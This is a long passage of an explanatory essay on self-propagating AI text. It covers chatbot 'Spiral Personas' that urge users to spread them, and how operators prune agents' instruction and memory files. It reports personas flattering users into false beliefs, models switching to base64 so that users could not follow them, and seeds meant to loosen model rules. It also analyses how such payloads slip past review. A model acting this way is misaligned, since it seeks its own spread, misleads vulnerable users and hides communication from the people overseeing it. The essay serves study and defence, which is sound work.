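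METR's categories for messages include questions, results and shared ideas, but not requests to pass a message on. Messages sharing information or ideas outnumbered questions and requests by about two to one. Many messages ended with the name to reply to, which is a request for an answer rather than another copy. Agents had little need to forward messages because everyone could read the board. However, the investigators were not looking for self-propagating instructions, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They warn that they may not have caught all the agents' mistakes.

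To measure how much the board changed what agents did, researchers could give the same model the same impossible tasks, with and without access to the old messages, and count how many agents turned to Hugging Face. METR could not run this experiment on the model that did most of the work, because OpenAI had deactivated that model after the incident.

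## Chatbot personas that ask users to spread them

Agents on Moltbook and on the OpenAI agents' message board could read each other's text directly. Ordinary chatbots can't, so their text reaches another conversation only if a person brings it there. In 2025 thousands of people did this for characters that had appeared in their ChatGPT conversations, often because the chatbot had asked them to.

A persona is the character that a language model plays in a conversation. In September 2025, the independent researcher Adele Lopez described personas that ask users to spread them in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. She called them Spiral Personas because they wrote so much about "the Spiral", a vague symbol of unity among AIs, self-awareness and growth.

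### The cases Lopez collected

Lopez read through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, over almost a month. She searched and took notes by hand because an AI assistant might have distorted the results. Few users had published their conversations, so she worked mainly from their posts.

In a typical case, a user announced in April 2025 that they had "awakened" their chatbot. In May the user introduced the persona on forums about AI sentience, with a long manifesto the model had written. The two now called themselves a "dyad", and the user's earlier interests disappeared from the account. By June they had a project, such as a new forum, a campaign for AI rights or a set of prompts to call up more personas. By July the model was writing almost all of the account's comments, and some personas held long conversations with each other while their users pasted the replies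 back and forth. Lopez warns that the timing and order varied a lot.

Psychosis was uncommon, and Lopez thought many cases were harmless, but she judged most cases parasitic because the model reinforced the user's false beliefs. The users most at risk seemed to be those with a history of psychedelic or heavy cannabis use, a mental illness or brain injury, or an interest in mysticism. She estimated that there were about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*. That is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users.

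Lopez found almost nothing matching the pattern before January 2025, a few cases over the next three months, and a sudden rise at the start of April. Nearly all the cases began with ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Since the model was almost a year old when cases rose, she looked for a cause among its updates, and she suspects the one of March 27. Many people blamed a late April update that made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it after four days, but the rise had begun weeks earlier.

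Memory is another possible cause of the rise. On April 10, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. This should have made personas last longer, since they would otherwise vanish with the chat, and users say it helped theirs. But the feature also came after the rise had started, unless OpenAI had already been testing it on a large scale, which Lopez doubts. It reached Europe late, according to SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi*. If memory was decisive, European cases should have lagged behind American ones, so comparing them would be a simple way to test this.

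### Seeds, spores and moves between models

A seed is a short prompt, usually a paragraph or two, that makes a model take on a Spiral Persona. Most of the seeds Lopez read evoked the character, included text meant to loosen the model's usual rules, and used odd pseudocode throughout. Dyads tested them and posted them for strangers to paste into their own chats. When Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5, about half produced that kind of persona.

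A spore is a collection of notes that define one persona, so that the user can restore it in a new chat or on another company's model. It does roughly what SOUL.md does for an OpenClaw agent, except that the user has to load it. Most users made spores for themselves, using guides written for people without technical skills, though a few spread theirs as widely as they could.

A seed can spread without containing a self-propagating instruction. It calls up the persona, the conversation turns to spreading the message, and the user posts another seed. The model can supply the request each time, unlike a chain letter, which contains the request in its text. This makes it hard to say how much information passes from one case to the next. One commenter on Lopez's post compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion transmits very little information because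 the other proteins could already misfold.

Personas moved between models fairly easily, often at the chatbot's suggestion. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*, CivAI, a nonprofit that educates the public about AI, found that most of the cases it examined had started with GPT-4o. Users had then taken them to newer or different versions of ChatGPT and to rival chatbots, including Claude, Grok and Gemini. Roughly three in ten of the personas that CivAI followed later organized a project. In an unchecked account, another commenter, who had spent months in what they called a trance-like state, said they had a model condense its persona into a short text. They said the text brought back the same character on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, but that OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, dropped out of character.

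Lopez also tested how much meaning survived in the strings of emoji and alchemical symbols that the personas exchanged. She asked several models to translate one such message. Most recovered similar broad themes, such as freedom of thought and the importance of community, but they disagreed on nearly everything else, and she rated the fidelity as poor.

### The pattern and the persona

In *Persona Parasitology* (2026), Raymond Douglas asks what the comparison with parasites would predict if taken seriously. He argues that the parasite is the pattern of information that replicates, which can exist in both people and models, and that the persona is only a symptom produced when a model reads that pattern. He compares the pattern to a virus, which can't move or act without a host.

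A persona's apparent intentions are distinct from the reasons the pattern spreads. Suppose two seeds call up equally kind characters, but one also leads the model to write about its dread of the chat ending. If users feel sorry for that character and post its seed more often, the seed will become more common. Nobody in this invented example is lying. The model expresses distress because the text prompts it to, and the user acts out of compassion. Douglas concludes that we can't judge a pattern by how nice its personas seem, or even by how nice they are, but he doesn't think this entitles people to ignore everything personas argue for.

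Parasitologists have long studied how a parasite's route from host to host affects the harm it does. A parasite that takes more from its host may produce more offspring, but it produces none if it kills the host too early. Douglas applied this reasoning to four routes.

| Route | What the user has to do | Harm to the user that Douglas expects |
|---|---|---|
| Long private relationship | Keep coming back for weeks or months | Low, because a user in hospital stops talking to the chatbot |
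| Posting and recruiting | Stay well enough to post | Higher, though a visibly unwell recruiter persuades fewer people |
| Text that enters the training data of later models | Upload it once | Possibly the highest |
| Exchange between models | Nothing | Uncertain, since harm to people no longer slows the spread |

He noted a complication in the second row, which is that a public breakdown attracts attention and might help a pattern spread. The table also assumes that more harmful patterns produce more harmful copies, which nobody has tested for seeds. If the harm depends mainly on the user's state of mind, the route can't select for it.

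### Douglas's predictions and what happened

Douglas expected clearly distinct variants to appear within about a year, some suited to long relationships, some to rapid posting, and some aimed at people with no interest in mysticism. He wrote that it would be evidence against strong selection if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, or if personas used several routes at once.

As of early October 2026, the published evidence goes against this prediction. Most of it originates with Lopez and CivAI, by way of an August report in The Verge that other outlets retold. Știrile ProTV describes a doctrine that stayed surprisingly constant across models and companies, with the same language, preoccupations and aim of promoting AI rights. Lopez's dyads mixed routes from the start, keeping up long relationships, recruiting on Reddit and writing manifestos, many of which were explicitly meant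 to reach the training data of later models.

Douglas had allowed that there might be too few generations for variants to diverge. About 45 weeks passed between April 2025 and February 2026, when GPT-4o left ChatGPT. If each seed took a week to produce the next, a variant copied 20% more often per generation would have become more than 3,000 times as common relative to its rivals. At two weeks per generation, the factor would still be about 55. Variants with an advantage of the size seen in chain letters therefore had time to become noticeable, if most cases descended from other cases.

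A search for spirals and alchemical symbols will miss variants that have dropped them. A persona that promised its users wealth instead of enlightenment, one of the alternatives Douglas suggested, might not appear in Lopez's or CivAI's records. The evidence shows that the Spiral cases stayed alike, but it is weaker on whether other variants branched off.

Douglas's second prediction was that behavior useful for spread, such as seeking continuity and recruiting others, would persist while decorative features changed. The behavior did persist, but so did the spiral imagery. Douglas had suggested that spirals might help with spread by evoking growth. If so, their survival fits his prediction, but few outcomes could then contradict it. Both the behavior and the imagery were already common when Lopez first looked, so their persistence doesn't show that competing versions lost out.

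He also expected patterns to evolve around any countermeasures within months. Lopez had seen early signs of evasion in 2025. Two personas held part of a conversation in base64, an encoding that people can't read at sight, and others hid messages in symbols. According to the accounts from August 2026, newer models are more cautious about the Spiral but not immune to it. Those accounts don't describe new variants that get past this caution.

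Finally, Douglas predicted that harm would split into many mild cases and some severe ones, with fewer in between, though he was least sure of this. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) instead propose that clinical cases of AI-associated delusion are the visible extreme of a continuous distribution. Nobody has measured the distribution, and quiet private relationships are the hardest cases to find because their users don't post.

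### After GPT-4o

The withdrawal of GPT-4o was close to a natural experiment. OpenAI retired the model in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but restored it for paying customers within days after users protested. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would watch usage before deciding when to retire the model, according to Fortune (2026). A petition drew 23,892 signatures, though the protests are hard to tie directly to Spiral Personas, according to Phonandroid's *ChatGPT a créé une nouvelle religion qui a déjà des adeptes*. Lopez noticed the phenomenon cooling in August and thought the retirement was probably the cause. Many Spiral accounts went quiet when the model left ChatGPT for good in February 2026, but she estimates that about half are still active, as SMARTmania reports.

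If the pattern could sustain itself, it should have kept growing on other models, because seeds and spores had been moving there for almost a year. One commenter on Douglas's essay thought that new cases at scale ended with GPT-4o, and took this as the clearest evidence that the behavior came from that model's training. Half of the accounts continued, which weakens this argument a little, but they could belong to existing dyads that never gave up rather than new cases.

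A phenomenon can look contagious and still depend on one source. If each case causes R further cases on average, and R is below 1, each spontaneous case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, including itself. With an R of 0.5, 10,000 cases would require 5,000 spontaneous ones. Seeds would have caused the other half, and users could truthfully describe catching the idea from someone else, but cases would dwindle within a few rounds once the model that started them was gone. This fits what happened after February 2026, though the R of 0.5 is invented and nobody has estimated the real value.

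### Belief, flattery and the search

Several commenters thought that describing the personas as parasites ignored people's reasons for spreading them. One, who writes as nostalgebraist, imagined describing Christianity as an unusual text that infects its hosts, who then build large halls in which to read it aloud. That description would leave out that Christians spread the text because they believe it. Someone who believes that a conscious being is in danger, and that posting will help, has an ordinary reason to post.

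Another commenter replied that the dynamics of copying don't depend on whether the claims are true. That is correct, but nostalgebraist's point still holds, because nobody can predict which texts will spread without knowing which features move people to pass them on. Selection can also operate when people believe what they copy. Readers of chain letters had reasons for copying them too, and a claim to be conscious and in need could raise a text's infection rate because people care. Lopez thinks that users acted out of both altruism and an inflated sense of their own importance, which the model had encouraged. Lucas Hansen of CivAI likewise told The Verge that the chatbot persuades users that they are pioneers of conscious AI with a message to spread.

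Flattery could explain much of this without any copying between users. In a post quoted by Willison, OpenAI explained that it updates its models with reinforcement learning, which makes answers that score highly on several reward signals more likely. If users liked mystical talk about themselves, training on their approval could have taught GPT-4o to offer more of it to people who seemed receptive. A few personas that opposed Spiralism seemed to mirror their users' views. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) gives a formal model in which a chatbot that tends to agree with its user can lead even a perfectly rational person to false beliefs. Warning users about the flattery makes this less frequent but doesn't eliminate it. In *Spiralism* (Jacobs, 2026), the psychiatrist Joe Pierre offers a similarly simple explanation, that people readily see a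 mind in a program that talks, and user and model then drift together.

The shared style probably comes from the models. Lopez later drew similar behavior from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ends in August 2024, before any case she knows of, so it can't have learned the behavior from 2025 seeds during training. Other commenters pointed to earlier models that wrote about recursion, dreams and their own awareness, and thought they recognized the tone of internet horror fiction. The payloads that Papadopoulos and colleagues bred for spread also turned to themes of resonance and persistence. All this points to attraction, as does Lopez's report that users were upset to find other people posting "their" insights, which suggests that the same ideas had arisen separately. She takes this as a sign of what the models want, but a tendency shared by copies of one model would have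 the same effect.

Text about the Spiral may still influence later models by entering their training data, as Pollak and colleagues note of extreme online writing about AI. Lopez and Douglas recommend filtering it out. The Gemma result suggests that filtering would weaken the underlying tendency but not eliminate it.

Lopez's method of finding cases makes the pattern look tidier than it was. She was investigating AI-induced psychosis when she recognized a pattern, and she then collected accounts that fitted it, using the alchemical triangles as a telltale sign. People who had the same conversations but never posted would not appear in her collection. Many who did post had almost no audience, according to SMARTmania, so an account devoted to recruitment may never have recruited anyone. Counting such accounts measures how often models produced a request to spread the message, not how often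 the request worked.

### Does selection amount to having a goal?

Lopez considered whether the personas were friends with understandable wishes, parasites that harm their users by accident or by design, or early attempts at a takeover, and she did not treat these views as mutually exclusive. She thought accidental parasitism most likely, in which case the result would resemble a strategy without anyone having planned it.

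How a system deals with a new obstacle shows whether it spreads by design or by accident. A planner can try another route at once. When a selected pattern meets an obstacle, most copies fail, and the pattern gets past it only if some variant happens to work and then multiplies. When moderators on ordinary Reddit forums removed the personas' posts, dyads founded their own forums. This took planning, but the person in each dyad could have done it. The switch to base64 is harder to explain this way. The two models changed their method within a single conversation, before any selection could have operated, and Lopez thinks their users no longer knew what the messages said. The models may have been pursuing secrecy or continuing a familiar kind of story about secretive machines.

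It seems reasonable to use "goal" only for systems that adjust their means in this way. By that standard, selection is not goal-directed, even when its results look purposeful. One objection to Douglas's essay is that chatbots don't evolve at all, because developers shape them by training and every copy of a model is identical. This is true of the weights but not of seeds and spores, which people copy and alter.

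Selection and goals can also combine. A model that reads a spore telling it to ensure the persona's survival may use all its ability to plan and persuade toward that aim while the text is in its context. Selection could then explain why the text contained that aim, even though the model did the planning. Douglas expects something like this mixture, with selection as the main cause, as it was for food customs that people followed without knowing why they were safe. To test whether this happens with Spiral Personas, researchers could remove every line about survival or spread from a set of spores, then load the original and edited versions into the same model. If the edited spores still produce personas that ask to be passed on, the aim comes from the model, and selection among spores isn't needed to explain it.

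## How operators and users edit the files and memories that agents keep

Users who moved Spiral Personas between chats chose which spores to keep, and operators make similar choices about the files their agents read. These choices are the basis of the main objection to the selection argument. If people regularly delete the notes they don't want, what lasts in a persistent store is largely what they leave there, and an instruction to keep a line does little to help it last. Cuadros and colleagues compare this to artificial selection, in which a farmer saves seed from the best plants.

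The objection depends on how often people look. Studies from 2025 and 2026 make it possible to estimate this for some stores.

### How fast people would have to delete

In the earlier worked example, the note with both requests met two agents per session, took hold in 5% of encounters and had a 4% chance per session of disappearing by itself. Let u be the chance per session that someone removes it. Then, very nearly,

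R = 0.1 / (0.04 + u)

With no removal, R is 2.5. It falls to 2.0 if the removal rate u is 0.01 per session and to exactly 1 if u is 0.06, so any higher rate stops the spread. At 0.06, someone deletes a copy after about 17 sessions on average, which is two and a half weeks for an agent that runs once a day and about eight hours for one that runs every half hour.

The 4% stands for losses through summaries and overwriting. A file that software reloads word for word has almost no such losses, so R is closer to 0.1/u. People would then have to remove the note in at least one session out of ten.

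| Store | Who writes it | Who reads it | What removes text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file in a code repository | Programmers, and agents working for them | Every agent session on the project | An edit, which version control records |
| A chatbot's saved memory | Mostly the chatbot | The same user's later chats | The user, on a settings page or by asking |
| An agent's own memory and identity files | Mostly the agent | The agent's later sessions | The agent, the operator, or a size limit |

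### Instruction files in code repositories

Programmers who use coding agents often add a file of instructions, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, to the project's repository. Agents read it at the start of every session. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also rereads the main project file from disk after summarizing a conversation, so the file bypasses compaction. The handbook advises users to review the file when rules conflict or the agent needs the same correction twice, and to ask for a reason for every addition and removal.

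Version control saves each set of changes as a commit, so researchers can see what people removed. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 such files. Depending on the tool, people had edited 59 to 67% of them more than once. The median commit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every tool. In a random sample of 100 later commits, 66 added instructions, 32 reworded them and at most 19 removed any. The median gap since the previous commit was 17 hours when people deleted single lines and less than an hour when they deleted whole sections, compared with 37 hours overall. People seem to have been tidying up what they had just written more than reviewing old text. An earlier, smaller study, *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025), found that half of 155 AGENTS.md files had never changed.

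Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 individual instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. Over a file's lifetime the number of instructions more than tripled on average. Assuming a constant rate, each commit to a file had about a 3% chance of deleting any given instruction, but a falling rate fitted better:

h(a) = 0.072 × e^(−0.222a)

Here a is the number of commits since someone added the instruction, and h is the chance that the next commit deletes it. This chance starts at 7.2%, halves every 3.1 commits and falls below 1% after ten. It shrinks so quickly that, under the fitted curve, 74.5% of instructions are never deleted individually.

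Wholesale rewrites, which cut at least three-quarters of a file's instructions, accounted for 67.2% of the instructions that disappeared. Among 52 files with long enough histories, the median file grew 4.8% per commit after the rewrite, compared with 2.8% before it.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why an instruction is there. Removing one instruction to see what changes isn't a full test, because another may have the same effect. The median file has 39 instructions, so testing every combination would take about 550 billion trials. Someone who remembers the reason for an instruction doesn't need these trials. In support of this, an instruction's own author was 1.33 times as likely to delete it as other people were, and fewer than 1% of instructions gave a reason. The evidence from repositories is a correlation, but people became less likely to delete an instruction as it aged.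 This fits poorly with the alternative that people delete instructions as they go out of date, which would make deletion more likely with age.

A self-propagating instruction is most likely to be removed in the first few commits after it is added. If it survives those, it is fairly unlikely to be removed before the next rewrite.

These rates are per commit to the file, but the formula uses rates per session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) matched 10,763 commits by coding agents with the version of the instruction file that each agent had at the time. There were 676 versions, or about 16 commits per version. If a session produces one commit, a 3% chance per change to the file becomes about 0.2% per session. Rewrites and deletions together removed about three times as many instructions as deletions alone, which raises u to about 0.6%. R would still be 2.2 in the worked example.

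The estimate is rough because the two studies used different samples and a few busy projects may dominate the averages. But to reach 6%, people would have to change the file about once every one and a half sessions. A more serious problem is that these rates mostly describe text that people wanted. People would presumably be quicker to delete an unexplained order to copy the file, if they read it.

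Many teams check text before it enters the file, which lowers the infection rate instead of raising u. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a rule file that changes only through pull requests, which colleagues can review before accepting. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), Hassanzadeh Aliabadi let three agent programs add log entries to his personal repository but required his approval for any change to a rule. Reviewers would have to reject 60% of copies to bring R down from 2.5 to 1. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a finding that users approve 93% of the permission prompts that agents show them. If reviewers approved copies at the same rate, R would fall only to 2.3. But most permission prompts concern harmless actions, so the figure doesn't show that people would approve a suspicious rule.

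### What a chatbot saves about its user

ChatGPT saves short notes about a user and uses them in later chats. The user can read, change and delete these notes. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,050 memory entries from 80 people who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. The researchers searched the messages behind these entries for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". They found an explicit request in 84 cases, or 4%, and concluded that ChatGPT had saved the other 96% without being asked.

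Requests to forget were therefore rare in conversation. The data don't show how often people deleted entries on the settings page, so u for this store is unknown. It probably varies a lot between users. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), several people who had built emotional support chatbots wanted to remove some conversations. One wanted to preserve everything, including the hard times, and another wanted to block memories temporarily and bring them back later.

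Deleting an entry may also leave the same information elsewhere. In an example from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a fact disappeared from the saved memories of Microsoft's Copilot, but Copilot still referred to it because it remained in the chat history. Asking ChatGPT to forget a fact did not remove it from the chat history either. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) describes a user who says they now own four bicycles and later asks the assistant to forget this. The user's first message contained no request, but the assistant had repeated the number in its congratulations, so the researchers had to delete that reply too.

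Saved memories help a text last but don't help it reach other people, because they are used only in the same user's chats. The objection that users can delete saved text is especially weak for Spiral Personas, because the only person who could delete the persona was often the one most attached to it.

### Files that agents write for themselves

Agents write and often edit their own memory files. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw's daily logs only grow, and the software silently prompts the agent to save durable information when a conversation is about to be compacted. In the study's experiments, memory carried over somewhat unreliably between sessions, so some notes presumably disappeared without anyone deciding to delete them.

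Claude Code keeps a similar memory alongside the instruction file. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user writes CLAUDE.md and Claude writes the automatic memory. The software loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of this memory per session, and subagents can keep their own memories. The personal reference site *Claude Code Memory* states that the feature is on by default and that users can edit or delete its files at any time. How often they do so is not known.

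Anthropic also offers a memory tool for developers who build their own agents. A model using the tool automatically receives instructions to keep its memory folder current and organized, and it can delete files that are no longer relevant.

Agents that edit files and memories by fixed rules can be slow to remove anything. *TellOnce* (2026), a system that learns rules from a user's corrections, removes an existing requirement only when the user explicitly retracts it. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested how memory systems treat stored shortcuts that go wrong only part of the time after the facts change. By the end of the test, the removal method of one system, ExpeL, had failed to retire 95.5% of 287 such shortcuts, and that of another, ACE, had failed to retire 80.8% of 312. One shortcut, which linked films to their producers' Academy Award nominations, passed 90 checks before the facts changed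 and failed 93 of 333 afterwards. Neither method retired it, perhaps because its successes still outnumbered its failures.

Some systems keep text they no longer use. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, describes one program that archives low-scoring memories and another that replaces old facts with new ones without erasing the old.

Operators can avoid the problem for identity files by making them read-only, so that no agent can copy a payload into them. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports on thirteen OpenClaw agents that were denied permission to change their own SOUL.md, to prevent their personalities from drifting. Zha and Wang include a similar restriction in their proposed defense. Memory files, however, have to stay writable to be useful.

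A scheduled wipe would limit those files without anyone reading them. Suppose that each agent in the worked example loses its memory every 25 sessions, with the wipes staggered. On average, a new host is halfway to its next wipe and may lose the note earlier, so it holds the note for about nine sessions. R is then about 0.9. The wipes would also delete useful notes, unless someone has moved them to a read-only file.

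### Keeping every memory or deleting some

Operators have a reason to prune memories even if they have never heard of self-propagating instructions. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared several memory policies on three agents running on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path and the third classified attacks on computer networks. Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored examples. After each task, the software decided whether to store the task and the agent's answer for reuse.

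The researchers used two kinds of judge. One was a language model, and the other compared answers with the known correct ones as a stand-in for careful human review. The deletion policy in the table removed records the agent had used several times with poor results. The figures are the shares of tasks each agent completed successfully.

| Policy | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
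| Add nothing to the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Keep everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Language model decides what to add | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Language model decides what to add and delete | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Accurate judge decides what to add | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Accurate judge decides what to add and delete | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Keeping everything was worse than adding nothing, although the difference was tiny for network attacks. Selective memory was better, but deletion helped consistently only when the judge was accurate. With the language model as judge, deletion lowered the third agent's success rate by more than seven points, apparently because the model removed good examples.

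Another policy deleted records that the agent had rarely retrieved. For hospital records, it cut the memory from 1,012 entries to 302 with no loss of accuracy. But it keeps any record that the agent retrieves often, so it would treat a payload like Lee and Tiwari's, which includes a sentence asking for the top importance rating, as a valuable memory.

Xiong and colleagues also found that agents closely imitated stored answers to similar tasks, including the mistakes. If the software stored the new answer, a mistake could spread to later tasks. Text can therefore multiply in a memory without containing an instruction to copy it. Deleting entries that led to poor results helps against copied mistakes, because they lower the score. It would not help against a harmless line with an instruction to keep it, because that line has no effect on the task.

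### What curation may miss

The most obvious weakness is that operators and users may not read the files. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, who probably maintained his rules more carefully than most people do, pruned them only once in six weeks. He also had a language model audit his documentation every month, and tested these audits on 47 statements known to be out of date. On average, one audit with Claude Sonnet 5.5 found half of them, and at least 93% of what it reported was correct. If each audit removed half the copies of a self-propagating note, the operator would need an audit every 11 sessions to reach a u of 0.06. For an agent that wakes every half hour, that means an audit every five and a half hours. Repeated audits might also keep missing the same copies. But a request to copy a text should be easier to find than an outdated statement, since the auditor doesn't have to compare it with anything.

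People who do read the files may be poor judges of what is useful. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures with and without the rules or checks he had added to prevent them. The agent finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure did not occur even without the fix. He had kept instructions and checks that the current model may no longer need, though this is one person's repository with three runs per condition. He also cites an experiment in which randomly sampled rules worked about as well as human-curated ones. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites a finding that instruction files add over 20% to running costs without generally raising success. If reviewers mostly judge by appearance, they will delete crude requests to copy a text and leave the ones that resemble good practice. A line telling agents to carry the project's rules over into every new project would probably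 pass. The line itself might be harmless, but agents would also copy anything else in the same file, like the riders in VanArsdale's chain letters.

Deleting a line from one file leaves copies in other people's templates, backups and shared packages intact. AgentWorm's marketplace route relied on such a package. Coding agents can also load packages of instructions called skills, which could carry text between projects in the same way. *Agent Skill Evolution* cites a survey of 2,853 repositories in which skills were still rare and instruction files dominated. In Chakrabarti's data, fewer than 1% of disappearances were moves to another file in the same repository. Nobody seems to have measured how often instructions pass from one repository to another. Without that figure, we can't tell whether R for instruction files is anywhere near 1, however seldom people delete them.

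Agents are also taking over the editing. Chakrabarti tested this in small simulated tasks where a language model maintained a list of instructions without knowing the requirements the list was supposed to cover. After 15 rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5's lists were 68% longer than the reference lists, while those of the more capable Claude Opus 5 were 572% longer. The reference lists had only two or three instructions, so the 572% figure amounts to about a dozen extra.

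Instruction lists stayed close to the minimum when the editor noted in a comment which failure each instruction was meant to fix, and later editors read those comments. Over 51 rounds, the excess was 1.4%, compared with 211% without comments. In tests on files from 11 real repositories, an agent with reconstructed comments cut 17% of the instructions, and agents followed the remaining ones slightly better. The repositories' own maintainers had cut 75%, and compliance had fallen.

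An agent that edits a file also reads the instructions in it, so a line such as "do not delete this" could directly influence what the agent deletes. None of these studies tested this. A simple experiment would be to have an agent tidy a memory folder in which half of the notes contain such a line and the rest contain a neutral one, and then compare the deletion rates.

Summaries could have a similar weakness. *A Life of Its Own* describes a companion program that tells its summarizer to choose memories for their meaning, emotional tone and significance to the relationship. Another program stores an importance score and reasons for keeping each memory. A persona's plea to be remembered would do well on all of these criteria. The designers presumably chose them because users value memories that meet them, so a program that kept the plea would be working as intended.

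### What editors can do that natural selection cannot

A person who finds a bad line in one file can search for it in every other file, whereas natural selection removes harmful genes one organism at a time. The formula with u leaves this out because it treats each copy separately. Suppose 100 agents hold the note and people have a 0.6% chance of removing each copy per session, the rough estimate for instruction files. The chance that someone removes at least one copy is 45% in any one session and over 90% within four. If the first discovery leads to a search, the outbreak can end while it is still small, even though u is ten times too low to stop it copy by copy.

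This is a strong reply to the worry about low removal rates, but it holds only if the person realizes that the line is spreading, rather than just deleting it as clutter, and has access to all the files. A company that runs every agent in its network could meet both conditions. On an open network with thousands of operators, each would have to find the line separately or hear about it from someone else. Removing every copy is also not enough if the agents have an independent reason to write the text again. OpenAI's agents, for example, resumed leaving messages after the company erased the old ones.

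A self-propagating instruction is also easier to recognize than most bad text. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that their payloads kept spreading only when the instruction to propagate was explicit and central to the text. They think this is why a warning in the system prompt was so effective, and why Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was very hard to infect, behaved as if it had already read the warning. If that holds generally, a request disguised well enough to pass review will usually be too weak to spread.

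It may not hold for slow spread. The note in the worked example spreads only because each host has 50 encounters, so it would seem to die out almost at once in a laboratory chain where each host has only a few. Experiments with short chains would miss such notes, as would the breeding procedure, which favored payloads that spread quickly.

Useful notes may outcompete contagious ones. Suppose a useful note has the same 4% chance of loss per session as the contagious one, but agents pass it on in only 2% of encounters and nobody wants to delete it. The useful note's R is then 1.0. The contagious note has the same R when u is 0.06, and the useful note gains on it when u is higher. Where space is limited, as in a memory that loads only 200 lines, an editor would also have less reason to cut the useful note.

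People can add useful text back after deleting it. In Chakrabarti's data, 60% of the additions that restated a former instruction restored one that a rewrite had removed. He suspects that maintainers added these rules again because the agent had gone back to its old mistakes. They would have no such reason to restore a line whose only effect is to get itself copied.

The comparison is less reassuring for a payload that contains both a request and a useful tip, because it has the advantages of each. A careful reviewer who judges by results would keep it. The sensible edit is to delete the request and leave the tip. This is easy in a text file, but someone has to read the whole note, not just check whether it helps.
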